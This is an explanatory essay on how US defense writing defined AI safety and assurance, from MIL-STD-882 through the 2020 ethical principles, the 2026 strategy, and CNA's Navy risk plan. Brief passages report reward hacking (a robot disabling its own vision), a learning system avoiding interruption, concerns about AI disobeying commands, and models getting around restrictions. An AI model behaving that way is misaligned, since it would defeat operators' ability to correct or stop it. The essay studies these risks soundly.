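# What "AI safety" and "assurance" meant in US national security before 2023

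## Safety, reliability and assurance before 2018

In US national security writing between 2018 and 2022, "AI safety" usually meant keeping military AI from causing unintended harm through malfunction, misuse by its operators or enemy interference. "Assurance" meant confidence, justified by arguments and evidence, that a system would do what its users required. Many researchers outside government used "AI safety" to refer to a different problem, in which a very capable system pursues goals its designers never intended. The defense terms come from the engineering of missiles, aircraft and computer networks, while the researchers' usage comes from a debate about machines more intelligent than people.

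Four organisations recur in the defense writing. The Defense Department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to speed the military's adoption of AI, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed it in 2022. CNA is the Navy's federally funded research center, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University. The Department had had a safety standard for nearly half a century when analysts at these organisations began to write about the safety of AI.

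### System safety and the risk grid

System safety is the discipline of finding the hazards in a design and removing or reducing them before anyone gets hurt. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces it to the American ballistic missile programs of the 1950s. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and had blamed most of its accidents on pilots. It could not do that with missiles, which had no pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of entering service. In one accident, an elevator's drive failed over the last five feet while lowering a missile after an exercise. The designers had planned the counterweights only for raising a fueled missile to fire it, and nobody had considered that the crew would have to lower one that was still fueled.

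Engineers used to investigate each accident and then correct its cause, an approach they called "fly–fix–fly". With nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense could not accept even the first accident. The Air Force issued a system safety specification in 1962, and the Department followed with its standard, MIL-STD-882, in June 1969.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, was the edition in force between 2018 and 2022. It defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", loss of property or damage to the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally causes such harm. The term "mishap" therefore covers a missile falling on its own launch site, but not one killing the people its crew aimed at. Since no weapon is free of every dangerous condition, in practice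 engineers seek "acceptable risk" within the limits of military effectiveness, time and cost.

Engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of a mishap, which together determine the risk. A Catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. A Critical one could cause permanent partial disability, hospitalize three or more people, or cost at least $1 million. A Marginal one could result in lost working days or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is Negligible. The grid below gives the resulting risk levels. The figures beside the letters are examples from an appendix, and each program may set its own.

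| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

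If the Army were buying a driverless supply truck, one hazard might be that its sensors miss a soldier walking behind it as it reverses. This could kill the soldier, so the severity is 1. If engineers put the chance of such a death at 5 in 10,000 over a truck's life (5 × 10⁻⁴), the probability is Remote, the code is 1D, and the risk is Serious. A contact strip on the bumper that cuts the engine might make the death a hundred times less likely, at 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the risk would still be Serious because the Remote band spans three powers of ten. To reach 1E, which is Medium, the engineers would have to reduce the probability by a further factor of more than five. They could instead limit the reversing speed to a crawl, so that a collision would at worst keep a soldier off work for a few days. The code would then be 3D, which is also Medium.

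The standard's order of preference is to remove the hazard by design, alter the design, add protective devices, add alarms and, last, use warnings such as one painted on the tailgate. A sixth letter, F, is reserved for hazards that designers have eliminated, so training and warnings cannot qualify a hazard for it. If the truck's risk stays at Serious, a representative of its users must formally concur before the responsible official accepts it.

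The grid needs a probability, which is often unavailable for software. The Department of Defense concedes in the same standard that estimating the chance of a single software function failing is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". The standard therefore rates software by how much authority it has over dangerous hardware and whether anyone could intervene. This rating and the severity of the possible harm determine a criticality index, which sets how much analysis and testing is required but doesn't estimate how often the software will fail. If the truck's software reverses it with no possibility of safe intervention, the software is classed as "Autonomous". If a death is also possible, the index is 1, the most demanding, and the program must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If a soldier has to complete each command,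 and independent back-up mechanisms cover each hazard, the index is 2 and analysing the code is no longer compulsory. A program that leaves index 1 work undone must record the software's contribution to risk as High.

The scheme is even harder to apply to software that learns from data. In *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, a summary of a Naval Postgraduate School project, Berzins (2021) found that existing guidance on software safety was meant for explicitly programmed systems. He also objected to the formula for risk because it implicitly treats the probability of a mishap as constant, although hostile action is far more likely in war than in peace.

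### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* argues at length that a system can be unsafe even if nothing in it breaks. She considers the opposite belief one of the most pervasive in engineering. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, often expressed as the mean time between failures. A failure therefore exists only in relation to a requirement, so a car's brakes have not failed if the driver brakes too late and hits the car in front.

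Her main example of reliable parts in an unsafe whole is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent, which was expected. The software engineers had learned from their colleagues that such signals would indicate a landing, so they wrote a program that shut down the descent engines too early, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. The spacecraft as a whole was arguably unreliable, since it crashed, but a whole system can also be reliable and unsafe. A chemical plant, for example, can make its product very reliably while it leaks poison into the neighborhood.

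A system can also be safe but unreliable, like a nuclear bomb with so many interlocks that it often fails to detonate on command. Leveson observes that, short of not building the bomb, the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make detonation less likely when it is wanted. Fail-safe machines involve the same trade-off, since they stop working and enter a harmless state when something breaks. This is not possible for every machine. An aircraft in flight often cannot shut down at the first sign of trouble, as a nuclear reactor can.

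Leveson distinguishes a system's requirements from the constraints on how it meets them. A chemical plant's requirement is to make chemicals, and a constraint is that it must not poison people nearby. In most systems, safety is a constraint of this kind and competes with the mission for money, time and performance.

### Assurance, and the testing behind it

"Assurance" entered defense language largely through computer security. The Defense Department's Directive 8500.1 of 2002 defined information assurance as measures that "protect and defend information and information systems" by ensuring their availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality and non-repudiation, which means that the sender of a message cannot later deny having sent it. Assurance in this sense meant actions people take to protect a network, such as encrypting it, backing it up and controlling who logs in. The Department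 replaced the term with "cybersecurity" in 2014.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, Congress defined software assurance as "the level of confidence that software functions as intended" and is free of vulnerabilities, whether planted deliberately or left by mistake. The 2012 safety standard had already taken a similar approach, calling for enough analysis of each piece of software to give sufficient confidence that it would perform as required. *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, which Wang and Englander wrote for an institute at Johns Hopkins University, applies this sense of the term to AI, defining assurance as justified confidence that a system will perform as expected.

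The Defense Department gets its evidence for such confidence from test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Testers run the system and record what happens, and evaluators judge what the results mean for its intended use. Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether it serves its users in the conditions where they will use it. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. The Mars lander's software, for example, met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong for the mission. The Department also separates developmental testing, which helps engineers as they build, from operational testing, in which military users try the system under realistic conditions.

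Autonomous machines strained this routine well before 2018. On the Defense Innovation Marketplace, a website for companies that do military research, the Department listed unpredictable environments, emergent behavior and "state-space explosion" among the special difficulties of testing autonomy. State-space explosion means that the number of situations a system might meet grows too quickly for any program of tests to cover them all.

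A Department working group published a strategy for the problem in 2015, and one of its three chairs, Stuart Young (2016), in *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*, presented its five goals to a conference of testers:

- tools for writing and analysing requirements, so that engineers can test and trace them;
- designs that leave evidence of sound decisions at every level;
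- evidence that accumulates from research through developmental to operational testing;
- monitors that predict and correct undesired behavior while the system is running;
- assurance arguments, meaning reusable cases that engineers assemble from earlier evidence.

The group was also leading a study of whether an autonomous system could earn a license task by task, somewhat like a human operator. Young acknowledged the obstacles, quoting a 2012 complaint by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, that programs often treated autonomy software "as an afterthought". By his figures, only 6 to 9 percent of the Department's autonomy development concerned new methods of testing and verification.

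### "AI safety" as a research field

The phrase "AI safety" has a different origin, in research on catastrophic risks from very advanced AI. According to Wang and Englander, this research began mainly in online communities and then grew into an interdisciplinary field. By the mid-2010s the field had institutes, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a much-discussed book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

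*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reconstructs the central argument. As AI systems become more capable, they also become more agentic, meaning better able to take long sequences of actions toward distant goals without supervision. Some of those goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing. One reason is that resources are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different aims would all tend to accumulate them. On this argument, a system could do great harm even if every part of it worked.

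Critics found such scenarios too speculative. In June 2016, two years before the Defense Department wrote its first AI strategy, six researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI company OpenAI partly addressed this criticism. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) treated "AI safety" as the public's name for reducing the risk of accidents in machine learning, and argued that accidents could be studied productively without invoking superintelligence. It defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results" because of a fault in its design or training. The definition excludes attacks on a system and its deliberate abuse, which the paper lists as related topics.

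The five problems follow from where in the process things go wrong, and a fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates each of them:

- Negative side effects arise when the objective covers the task and nothing else, so that the robot knocks over a vase because that way is quicker.
- Reward hacking is scoring well by a trick, as when a robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
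- Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behavior when the true objective is too expensive to check often: the robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but can seldom ask whose they are.
- Safe exploration means learning by trial without ruinous trials, so the robot may experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift is the ability to cope when conditions differ from those in training, since habits from an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

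None of these has an easy remedy. In the vase example, a designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but cannot list every object it should leave alone. She might instead penalise all change, in proportion to the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀, but the robot would then have a reason to resist every change, including those that people make. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive, but passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the room, so a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing.

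Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with setting the field's early technical agenda. It was still a common starting point in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* matched three of its problems with real cases to find what the taxonomy had missed. Amodei and colleagues had a sizable literature to review on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking, where they called their own proposals preliminary. In 2018 researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind regrouped problems of this kind under specification, robustness and assurance, and CSET later based its own account of AI safety on these three headings.

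## AI safety in the Defense Department's 2018 strategy and 2020 principles

The Defense Department adopted its first AI strategy in the summer of 2018 and released a 17-page public summary on 12 February 2019. The Department named "Leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of four focus areas in the summary but did not define "AI safety" anywhere in it. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, said at the time that the Department had promised to use AI only when it was safe but had not said precisely what that required. The Department did not publish the full strategy, which may have been more exact.

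In June 2018, Google announced that it would leave Project Maven, which used AI to search drone video for possible targets, after thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work. Defense One's preview of the strategy, *The Pentagon’s First AI Strategy Will Focus on Near-Term Operations — and Safety*, reported that the Pentagon was drafting ethical principles and consulting academics partly to appease skeptics in Silicon Valley. A Google employee who had joined the protest told Defense One that a list of principles would probably not change their mind.

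### The actions listed under the heading

The Department of Defense listed six actions under "military ethics and AI safety", most of which address a particular kind of harm. The most technical is to fund research into AI that is less prone to accidents, more resistant to hacking and "adversarial spoofing", less likely to behave unexpectedly and less biased. Spoofing means feeding a system false signals, such as a decoy that its sensors register as a tank. The Department also promised new methods of testing, stronger cybersecurity and attention to "emergent effects", which arise when two or more systems interact. For example, two drones might each avoid obstacles well but block each other in a narrow street because each keeps giving way.

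Another action is research into "explainable AI", which lets users see what an output is based on. DARPA, the Department's advanced research agency, was already funding such work. Part of the danger here is that the operator may trust a wrong output or ignore a right one.

The Department also wanted an open, international research program to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". A miscalculation between two countries could start a crisis even if all their machines worked as designed. Leveson similarly argued that a system made of reliable parts can be unsafe, but here the system includes an adversary's forces.

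The action on civilian casualties differs from the others because it treats AI as a way to make war safer. Software might help commanders avoid killing civilians by giving them a better picture of where civilians are. Elsewhere in the summary, the Department also expected AI to warn operators of aircraft, ships and vehicles of hidden dangers. These benefits depend on the other actions in the list, since a commander who relies on a faulty picture may do more harm than one who has none. The two remaining actions, writing principles for the Department and promoting guidelines for other countries' militaries, do not address any other kind of failure.

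The 2018 strategy also uses "safe" in a much narrower sense than "AI safety" has in the heading above it. The research action calls for AI that is "safe, secure, and robust", and the promises that follow roughly match those adjectives: fewer accidents, more resistance to attack and less unexpected behavior. The JAIC's duties similarly included "ethics, safety, cybersecurity" as separate items.

All these actions concern harm that the American side does not intend. As in the 2012 safety standard, killing an enemy as planned is not a safety failure. Unlike the standard, however, the strategy has no risk grid, and it does not specify how rare an accident should be or who could accept the risk of one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reviewed nine of the Department's AI strategies and plans, including this one. MeriTalk, a news site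 on government technology, reported that the GAO found they lacked full descriptions of the risks of adopting AI.

The summary also gives advice that is hard to reconcile with system safety. The Department of Defense wanted a culture of "rapid learning by failing quickly, early, and on a small scale", and told the JAIC to break down the sharp division between research and operations. System safety had begun by rejecting this kind of trial and error for nuclear weapons. Failing on a small scale is reasonable for software that orders spare parts, but the summary does not say which uses it is acceptable for. It does recognise that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into complex work.

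### "Both near- and long-term AI safety"

The Department introduced the six actions as part of its commitment to "both near- and long-term AI safety". To AI researchers at the time, "long-term" safety usually meant addressing risks from future systems far more capable than those in use, so they could easily have taken the phrase as a promise to work on such risks.

Nothing else in the summary supports this reading. All six actions apply to systems that the Department was already building or buying, and none is marked as long-term. The summary counts as AI any machine that can do work for which people would ordinarily need their intelligence, and does not discuss general AI. Elsewhere, it uses "long-term" to describe stable research funding and refers to peace and stability "in the long run". The JAIC was to emphasise "near-term execution and AI adoption", while DARPA and the military laboratories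 created technology for the longer term. "Long-term AI safety" could equally have meant stability between states, the safety of a system over decades of service, or the control of very capable machines.

No drafter appears to have explained the phrase in public. The closest explanation came from an unnamed official with direct knowledge of the strategy, who spoke to Defense One before its release. The official said that the Department had treated AI as a matter for scientists for 50 years, and that using it in operations meant having "to think more seriously about ethics and safety". This explains why the Department needed a near-term policy, but not why the phrase also mentions the long term.

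The words "assurance" and "align" became important later. The summary never uses "assurance", although it mentions testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It uses "align" only for matching industry's leadership in AI with the needs of defense, and for fitting the JAIC's work to the Department's adoption of cloud computing. It never mentions aligning an AI system's goals with those of its users. The closest it comes is a promise of "less unexpected behavior", but such behavior can result from a broken sensor as well as from a badly chosen objective.

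### Directive 3000.09

The Department cited Directive 3000.09, which it had issued in 2012 to govern autonomy in weapons, as an example of existing policy on safe and ethical use. It summarised the directive's purpose as minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that nobody meant to happen, such as fire on friendly troops or civilians. Probability and consequences are also the two axes of the risk grid, so the directive applies the older idea of safety to weapons that choose their own targets.

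The directive requires rigorous testing of the weapon in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must have a clear interface, and commanders and operators must have suitable training. The weapon must also allow them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that chooses and attacks targets on its own once someone has switched it on, and weapons under human supervision are only one variety. Defense One therefore overstated the rule when it reported that a person must always be available to oversee and override such a weapon. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the government had chosen the word "appropriate" because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. The right level depends on factors such as what the weapon does, how close civilians are and what the mission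 is. People can therefore exercise judgment before launch, when they decide where and when to use the weapon, as well as afterwards.

The directive has large gaps as a policy on AI safety. In its 2019 *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside technology experts, observed that the directive addresses neither AI as such nor any AI outside weapons. Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two cancelled American drones of the 1980s designed to attack radars, would have counted as autonomous weapons although they had no AI. The submarine-hunting vessels Sea Hunter and Orca can carry AI, but do not need the directive's senior review because they are unarmed. The directive exempts mines and does not cover software that ranks soldiers for promotion.

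### From the strategy to the five principles

In July 2018 the Department had asked the Board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for AI. Over 15 months the Board consulted more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments, and tested its draft in a tabletop exercise and a classified session with a "red team", whose job was to find weaknesses. It published its proposal in October 2019, with a much longer supporting document.

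The Defense Innovation Board wanted the Department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its model of a safe technology was the Navy's nuclear reactors, which by its account had powered warships for over 162 million miles without a reactor accident or any release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life. The Board added that it was not proposing AI for nuclear forces. The comparison shows what a culture of precise engineering can achieve, but the Board also gave a reason to doubt that this approach transfers easily to AI. It wrote in the supporting document that established testing methods work for older systems, but that researchers did not yet know how best to test newer forms of machine learning.

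Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the five principles on 24 February 2020. The final text, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, differs from the Board's proposal in ways that matter for safety. The table compares the proposed and final wording of the two principles most concerned with safety.

| Principle and element | Board's proposal, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
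|---|---|---|
| Reliable: where it applies | an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Reliable: qualities to establish | safety, security and robustness | safety, security and effectiveness |
| Reliable: the duty | "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" |
| Governable: what to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
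| Governable: how to stop a system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| Governable: when to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

The word "harm" appears in two of the Board's five principles but in none of the Department's. The Board also wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, as well as their development, deployment and use. The Department kept the other three but left out "outcomes". It gave no reasons for these changes when it announced its principles.

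### "Reliable"

The "reliable" principle is much broader than reliability in the engineering sense because it includes safety and security. Leveson's objection to treating safety as a form of reliability applies to the principle's name, but its text lists safety separately, so a system cannot satisfy the principle just by being effective.

The principle limits testing to "defined uses", much as engineers consider a machine reliable only under given conditions. The Army might test a driverless supply truck on the roads of its own bases and find it safe, secure and effective there. Those tests would not justify sending it through a crowded market, a different use that would need its own evidence. Because the principle covers a system's whole life, a software update or a new kind of sensor should also lead to new testing.

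Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" weakened the principle somewhat. A robust truck keeps performing acceptably when mud covers a camera or an enemy places a misleading sign by the road, but a truck could be judged effective for usually delivering its supplies in tests that included neither problem. The change from "tested and assured" to "subject to testing and assurance" is subtler. The Board's wording means that someone has established that the system is safe, while the Department's could mean only that the system undergoes a process, whatever the result.

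In explaining its proposal, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that "AI assurance", a term missing from the 2018 strategy, needed more study. The Board described several obstacles. A system that keeps learning changes after it is tested, so someone has to verify it while it runs. Some predictions can't be compared with a known truth. If mechanics replace an engine because a program predicted its failure, for instance, nobody learns whether the engine would have failed. Combinations of systems are harder still, and the Board conceded that testing all their parts in realistic, changing environments might be impossible.

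Its remedies were mostly ways to build confidence from partial evidence. It recommended that engineers write down their assumptions about the data, sensors and operating environment, and test whether unusual inputs drastically change a system's behavior. It also recommended that testers rely more on simulation and red teams. The amount of assurance was to depend on what was at stake, and where no life, well-being or property was at risk, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required".

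The Board also briefly mentioned the problem of wrong goals. It wanted objective performance measures that would detect a system stuck in an undesirable solution, or the error of "mis-specifying a goal or value-function". A value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from a given situation, which guides what the system does next. Mis-specifying a goal is close to reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the Board cited in the same document. However, the Board treated a mis-specified goal as something that good tests would reveal, and did not discuss how to write a better one.

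The Board cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for distribution shift but described the problem differently. In the Board's description, a system keeps learning in a new environment and picks up unwanted behavior there. The paper, by Amodei and colleagues, also covers systems that have stopped learning and fail in a new environment because what they learned earlier no longer suits it. A program manager relying on the Board's description might wrongly suppose that freezing a model before deployment solves the problem.

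### "Governable"

The "governable" principle is based on the expectation that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. Designers should therefore build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate. Disengaging a system may mean taking it off one task, while deactivating it means switching it off. The driverless truck might detect that it has left the mapped roads and request instructions from a soldier, or halt. The Defense Innovation Board wanted designers to start with a list of possible failures, including enemy manipulation, influences that nobody had modeled, a system's ability to modify itself, and errors in how it works with people.

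A machine that learns can be difficult to switch off because it may learn to avoid interruptions. Suppose the truck's software learns by earning a reward for each delivery, and guards often stop the truck at one gate. The software receives less reward on that route and may learn to avoid the gate, although nobody told it to. The Board referred to research on "safe interruptibility" by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, two AI safety researchers, who showed that some learning systems can learn the best behavior despite interruptions. The Board called this "no easy task" for systems that learn continually.

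The Board did not require an off switch on every AI system. It noted in a footnote that the military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". It added that "concerns over AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and gave this as the reason for its wording. This footnote comes closer than anything in the strategy to the researchers' worry about systems that pursue goals of their own, and resembles what they call the off-switch problem. The Department left the explanation out when it adopted the requirement.

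The Department dropped the word "escalatory", which had referred to a more immediate danger. If one side's AI responds to the other's within fractions of a second, the two could escalate a confrontation before anyone had time to intervene. The Board compared this to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs drive prices down by reacting to one another. Exchanges halt trading when prices reach set limits, and the Board thought the military could similarly limit the force a system may use, separate cyber systems from one another or require authorisation at several stages. The adopted wording still covers unintended escalation as a form of "unintended behavior" but no longer mentions it explicitly. It also no longer provides for automatic shutdown, which would be needed in a confrontation too fast for people to stop.

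### Shanahan and the work of carrying out the principles

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, had previously run Project Maven. When the Department adopted the principles, he explained "governable" to reporters by saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behavior, according to *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), an Associated Press story in the Alva Review-Courier.

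Shanahan had also opposed using AI for nuclear command. In August 2019 two scholars with ties to the Air Force proposed an American AI-based system for this purpose, modeled on a Russian one that can order retaliation if the country's leaders are dead. Later that month, at an event on assuring AI, Shanahan and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that they personally thought such systems should not be deployed, according to the Defense Innovation Board. The following day Shanahan told reporters that he did not want potential adversaries to have a fully AI-enabled force when the United States had none, and that some decisions might have to be made in microseconds. He wanted people to be able to stop a machine, but he also expected to need machines in situations where people could hardly keep up. The Board's proposal for automated shutdown was one way to meet both needs.

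The principles set no numbers for "reliable" or "governable", such as an acceptable rate of failure or a maximum time for shutting a system down. The Board had recommended benchmarks for reliability and a classification of the Department's uses of AI by ethical, legal and safety risk. CNA analysts nonetheless complained that ethics was crowding out safety. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (Department of Defense, 2022) repeated the five principles word for word and set out to turn them into procedures. Its aims included "justified confidence" among the operators of AI, a library of test measures, and guidance for turning the principles into "testable conjectures". More than two years after adopting the principles, the Department was still considering whether it needed a procedure to check that weapons were consistent with them, and it still planned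 to add them to Directive 3000.09.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department replaced its 2018 strategy in November 2023. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued another on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memorandum that does not contain the word "safety". By then the Department was also calling itself the Department of War, under a 2025 executive order.

Hegseth's 2026 memorandum for the Department of War uses "alignment" once, in a passage on speed, where he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define the term. He may have meant that a model might not fully share its users' aims, which is how AI researchers would understand it, or that offices might be poorly coordinated, since "aligned" and "aligns" elsewhere in the memorandum refer to agreement between policies. "Risk" appears in only one other sentence, where he told the Department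 to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if it were at war. The 2012 safety standard uses "risk" only for mishaps, but Hegseth also used it for the danger of falling behind.

Testing had been the Department's main way of establishing safety in both 2018 and 2020. Hegseth later ordered the removal of "blockers", in a list that includes certification and test and evaluation. The order could mean removing whatever slows testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing itself as an obstacle. Defense One (2026) interpreted the blockers as including "responsible AI" and ethical considerations, although the memorandum deals with responsible AI separately. A new board can waive requirements that are not in statute, and this power appears to extend to the five principles, which are Department policy and not law.

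The Department of War also wanted to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The 2020 principles require testing for each defined use across a system's life, and a month leaves little time to repeat that testing for every new model. Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" to mean using models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without a supplier's restrictions on lawful military uses. He told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum, but did not repeal the principles.

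The White House partly changed direction in June 2026. Klare (2026) reported in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that a presidential memorandum on national security called for rigorous testing to "assure" the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. Three of these qualities come from the Department's 2002 definition of information assurance, and safety is not among the five. Klare attributed the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their programmers' restrictions, and partly to disputes over how far AI companies could limit military use of their products.

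The 2020 principles were still the basis of the Department's policy on responsible AI when GAO auditors reviewed it in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the policy as the Department's way of ensuring "the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems", so the auditors were still using the word "safety", which Hegseth had left out, for the rules he had left in place. The office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

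## Safety as avoiding accidents: CNA's plan for the Navy

The Defense Department promised AI safety in its 2018 strategy but did not define the term. *AI Safety* (Lewis 2019), by the CNA analyst Larry Lewis, gave the fullest account of what the term meant in practice. It set out a plan for the Navy to find and reduce the risks of its own AI. These were mostly risks of accidents, such as a ship shooting down a friendly aircraft or a drone straying across a border.

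In an earlier paper, *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) compared the dangers that people commonly feared from military AI with those he expected forces to meet. He cited the oil company BP as a warning. Its chief executive made safety his priority in 2007 and required staff to put lids on their coffee cups while walking, but three years later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis thought the debate about military AI was similarly focused on the wrong risks, including the end of humanity. He was more worried about poor training data, tests designed for predictable machines, and operators who did not understand their equipment.

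Lewis also argued that people control the use of force through much more than the decision to pull a trigger. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal made protecting civilians a priority for the international force. Planners began to position troops and snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs, and they used more surveillance to learn what normal life in an area looked like. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time. Lewis applied this idea in the Navy plan, arguing that commanders can often prevent an accident long before a person or a machine decides to fire.

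### Risk management, step by step

The plan follows a general method from the International Organization for Standardization. Managers establish the context, identify the risks, analyse and evaluate them, address them, monitor the results, and start again.

The Navy had recently come to depend on industry. In 2010 the five largest American technology companies spent six times as much on research and development as the government spent on information technology research, and in 2018 they spent 15 times as much. Lewis concluded that the Navy lacked the expertise to do basic research on the weaknesses of AI and would have to learn about them from companies and universities. The Navy wanted AI for autonomous functions such as navigation, for decision aids that filter information for a commander, and for optimisation, such as predicting when an engine will need repair.

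Lewis then identified the harms that would count as safety failures:

- inadvertent or improper engagements, such as fratricide (fire on friendly forces) and civilian casualties;
- unintended behavior that leads to escalation and conflict;
- inadvertent actions that lead to collisions with military, commercial or civilian craft.

A collision or the downing of a friendly aircraft would also be a mishap under the Department's 2012 safety standard. Escalation fits the standard's risk grid less well, because the damage depends on how an adversary interprets the machine's actions.

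Three general risks of AI could contribute to these harms. The first is bias, which could make a system more likely to mark members of some groups as targets. The second is that a system's outputs can be hard to predict or to explain afterwards. Google's engineers did not know what move their Go-playing program AlphaGo would make next. That is harmless in a board game, but an aircraft that unexpectedly crossed a contested border could start a crisis. The third is tampering. An enemy could corrupt the training data or alter an image so that a model misclassifies it.

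Lewis was inconsistent about bias. He listed it as a general safety risk, but later contrasted safety risks with "other risks such as bias and lack of explainability". His only worked example of a general risk concerns fairness in American policing. He chose it because bias had been the greatest concern at that year's United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. He describes several measures of fairness and explains that improving one makes others worse. This is useful to a police department but gives the Navy little help in preventing collisions at sea.

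Decision aids and autonomous systems carry further risks. A decision aid may overload its users, or they may trust it too much or too little. If it learns from them, it could also pick up their bad habits. For autonomous weapons, Lewis drew on his analysis of earlier incidents involving people. In most cases of fratricide, someone on the same side knew that the target was friendly, but the shooter never heard. Sometimes troops marked themselves with orange panels that an infrared sensor could not pick up. Civilians died because they walked into the target area at the last minute, because the shooter confused them with a fighter whose path they had crossed, or because nobody waited for a safer moment. An autonomous weapon could repeat all these errors, but a list of human mistakes will leave out any that only machines make.

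The analysis step is the least developed part of the plan. Unlike engineers using the 2012 standard, Lewis did not estimate the severity or probability of any of his risks. He had come closer to a measure in 2018, when he adopted a standard from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that a machine should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. Analysts could check this against operational records. Such records from Afghanistan had shown that drones were more likely to cause civilian casualties than crewed aircraft. But a new weapon has no such records, so its first users would have to rely on tests.

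### The accidents behind the plan

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In Lewis's account, the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and the operator approved without checking the other available information. Lewis used the case as an example of excessive trust.

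John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that commanders had become cautious after Patriot shot down a British Tornado earlier in the war. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed missile, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it.

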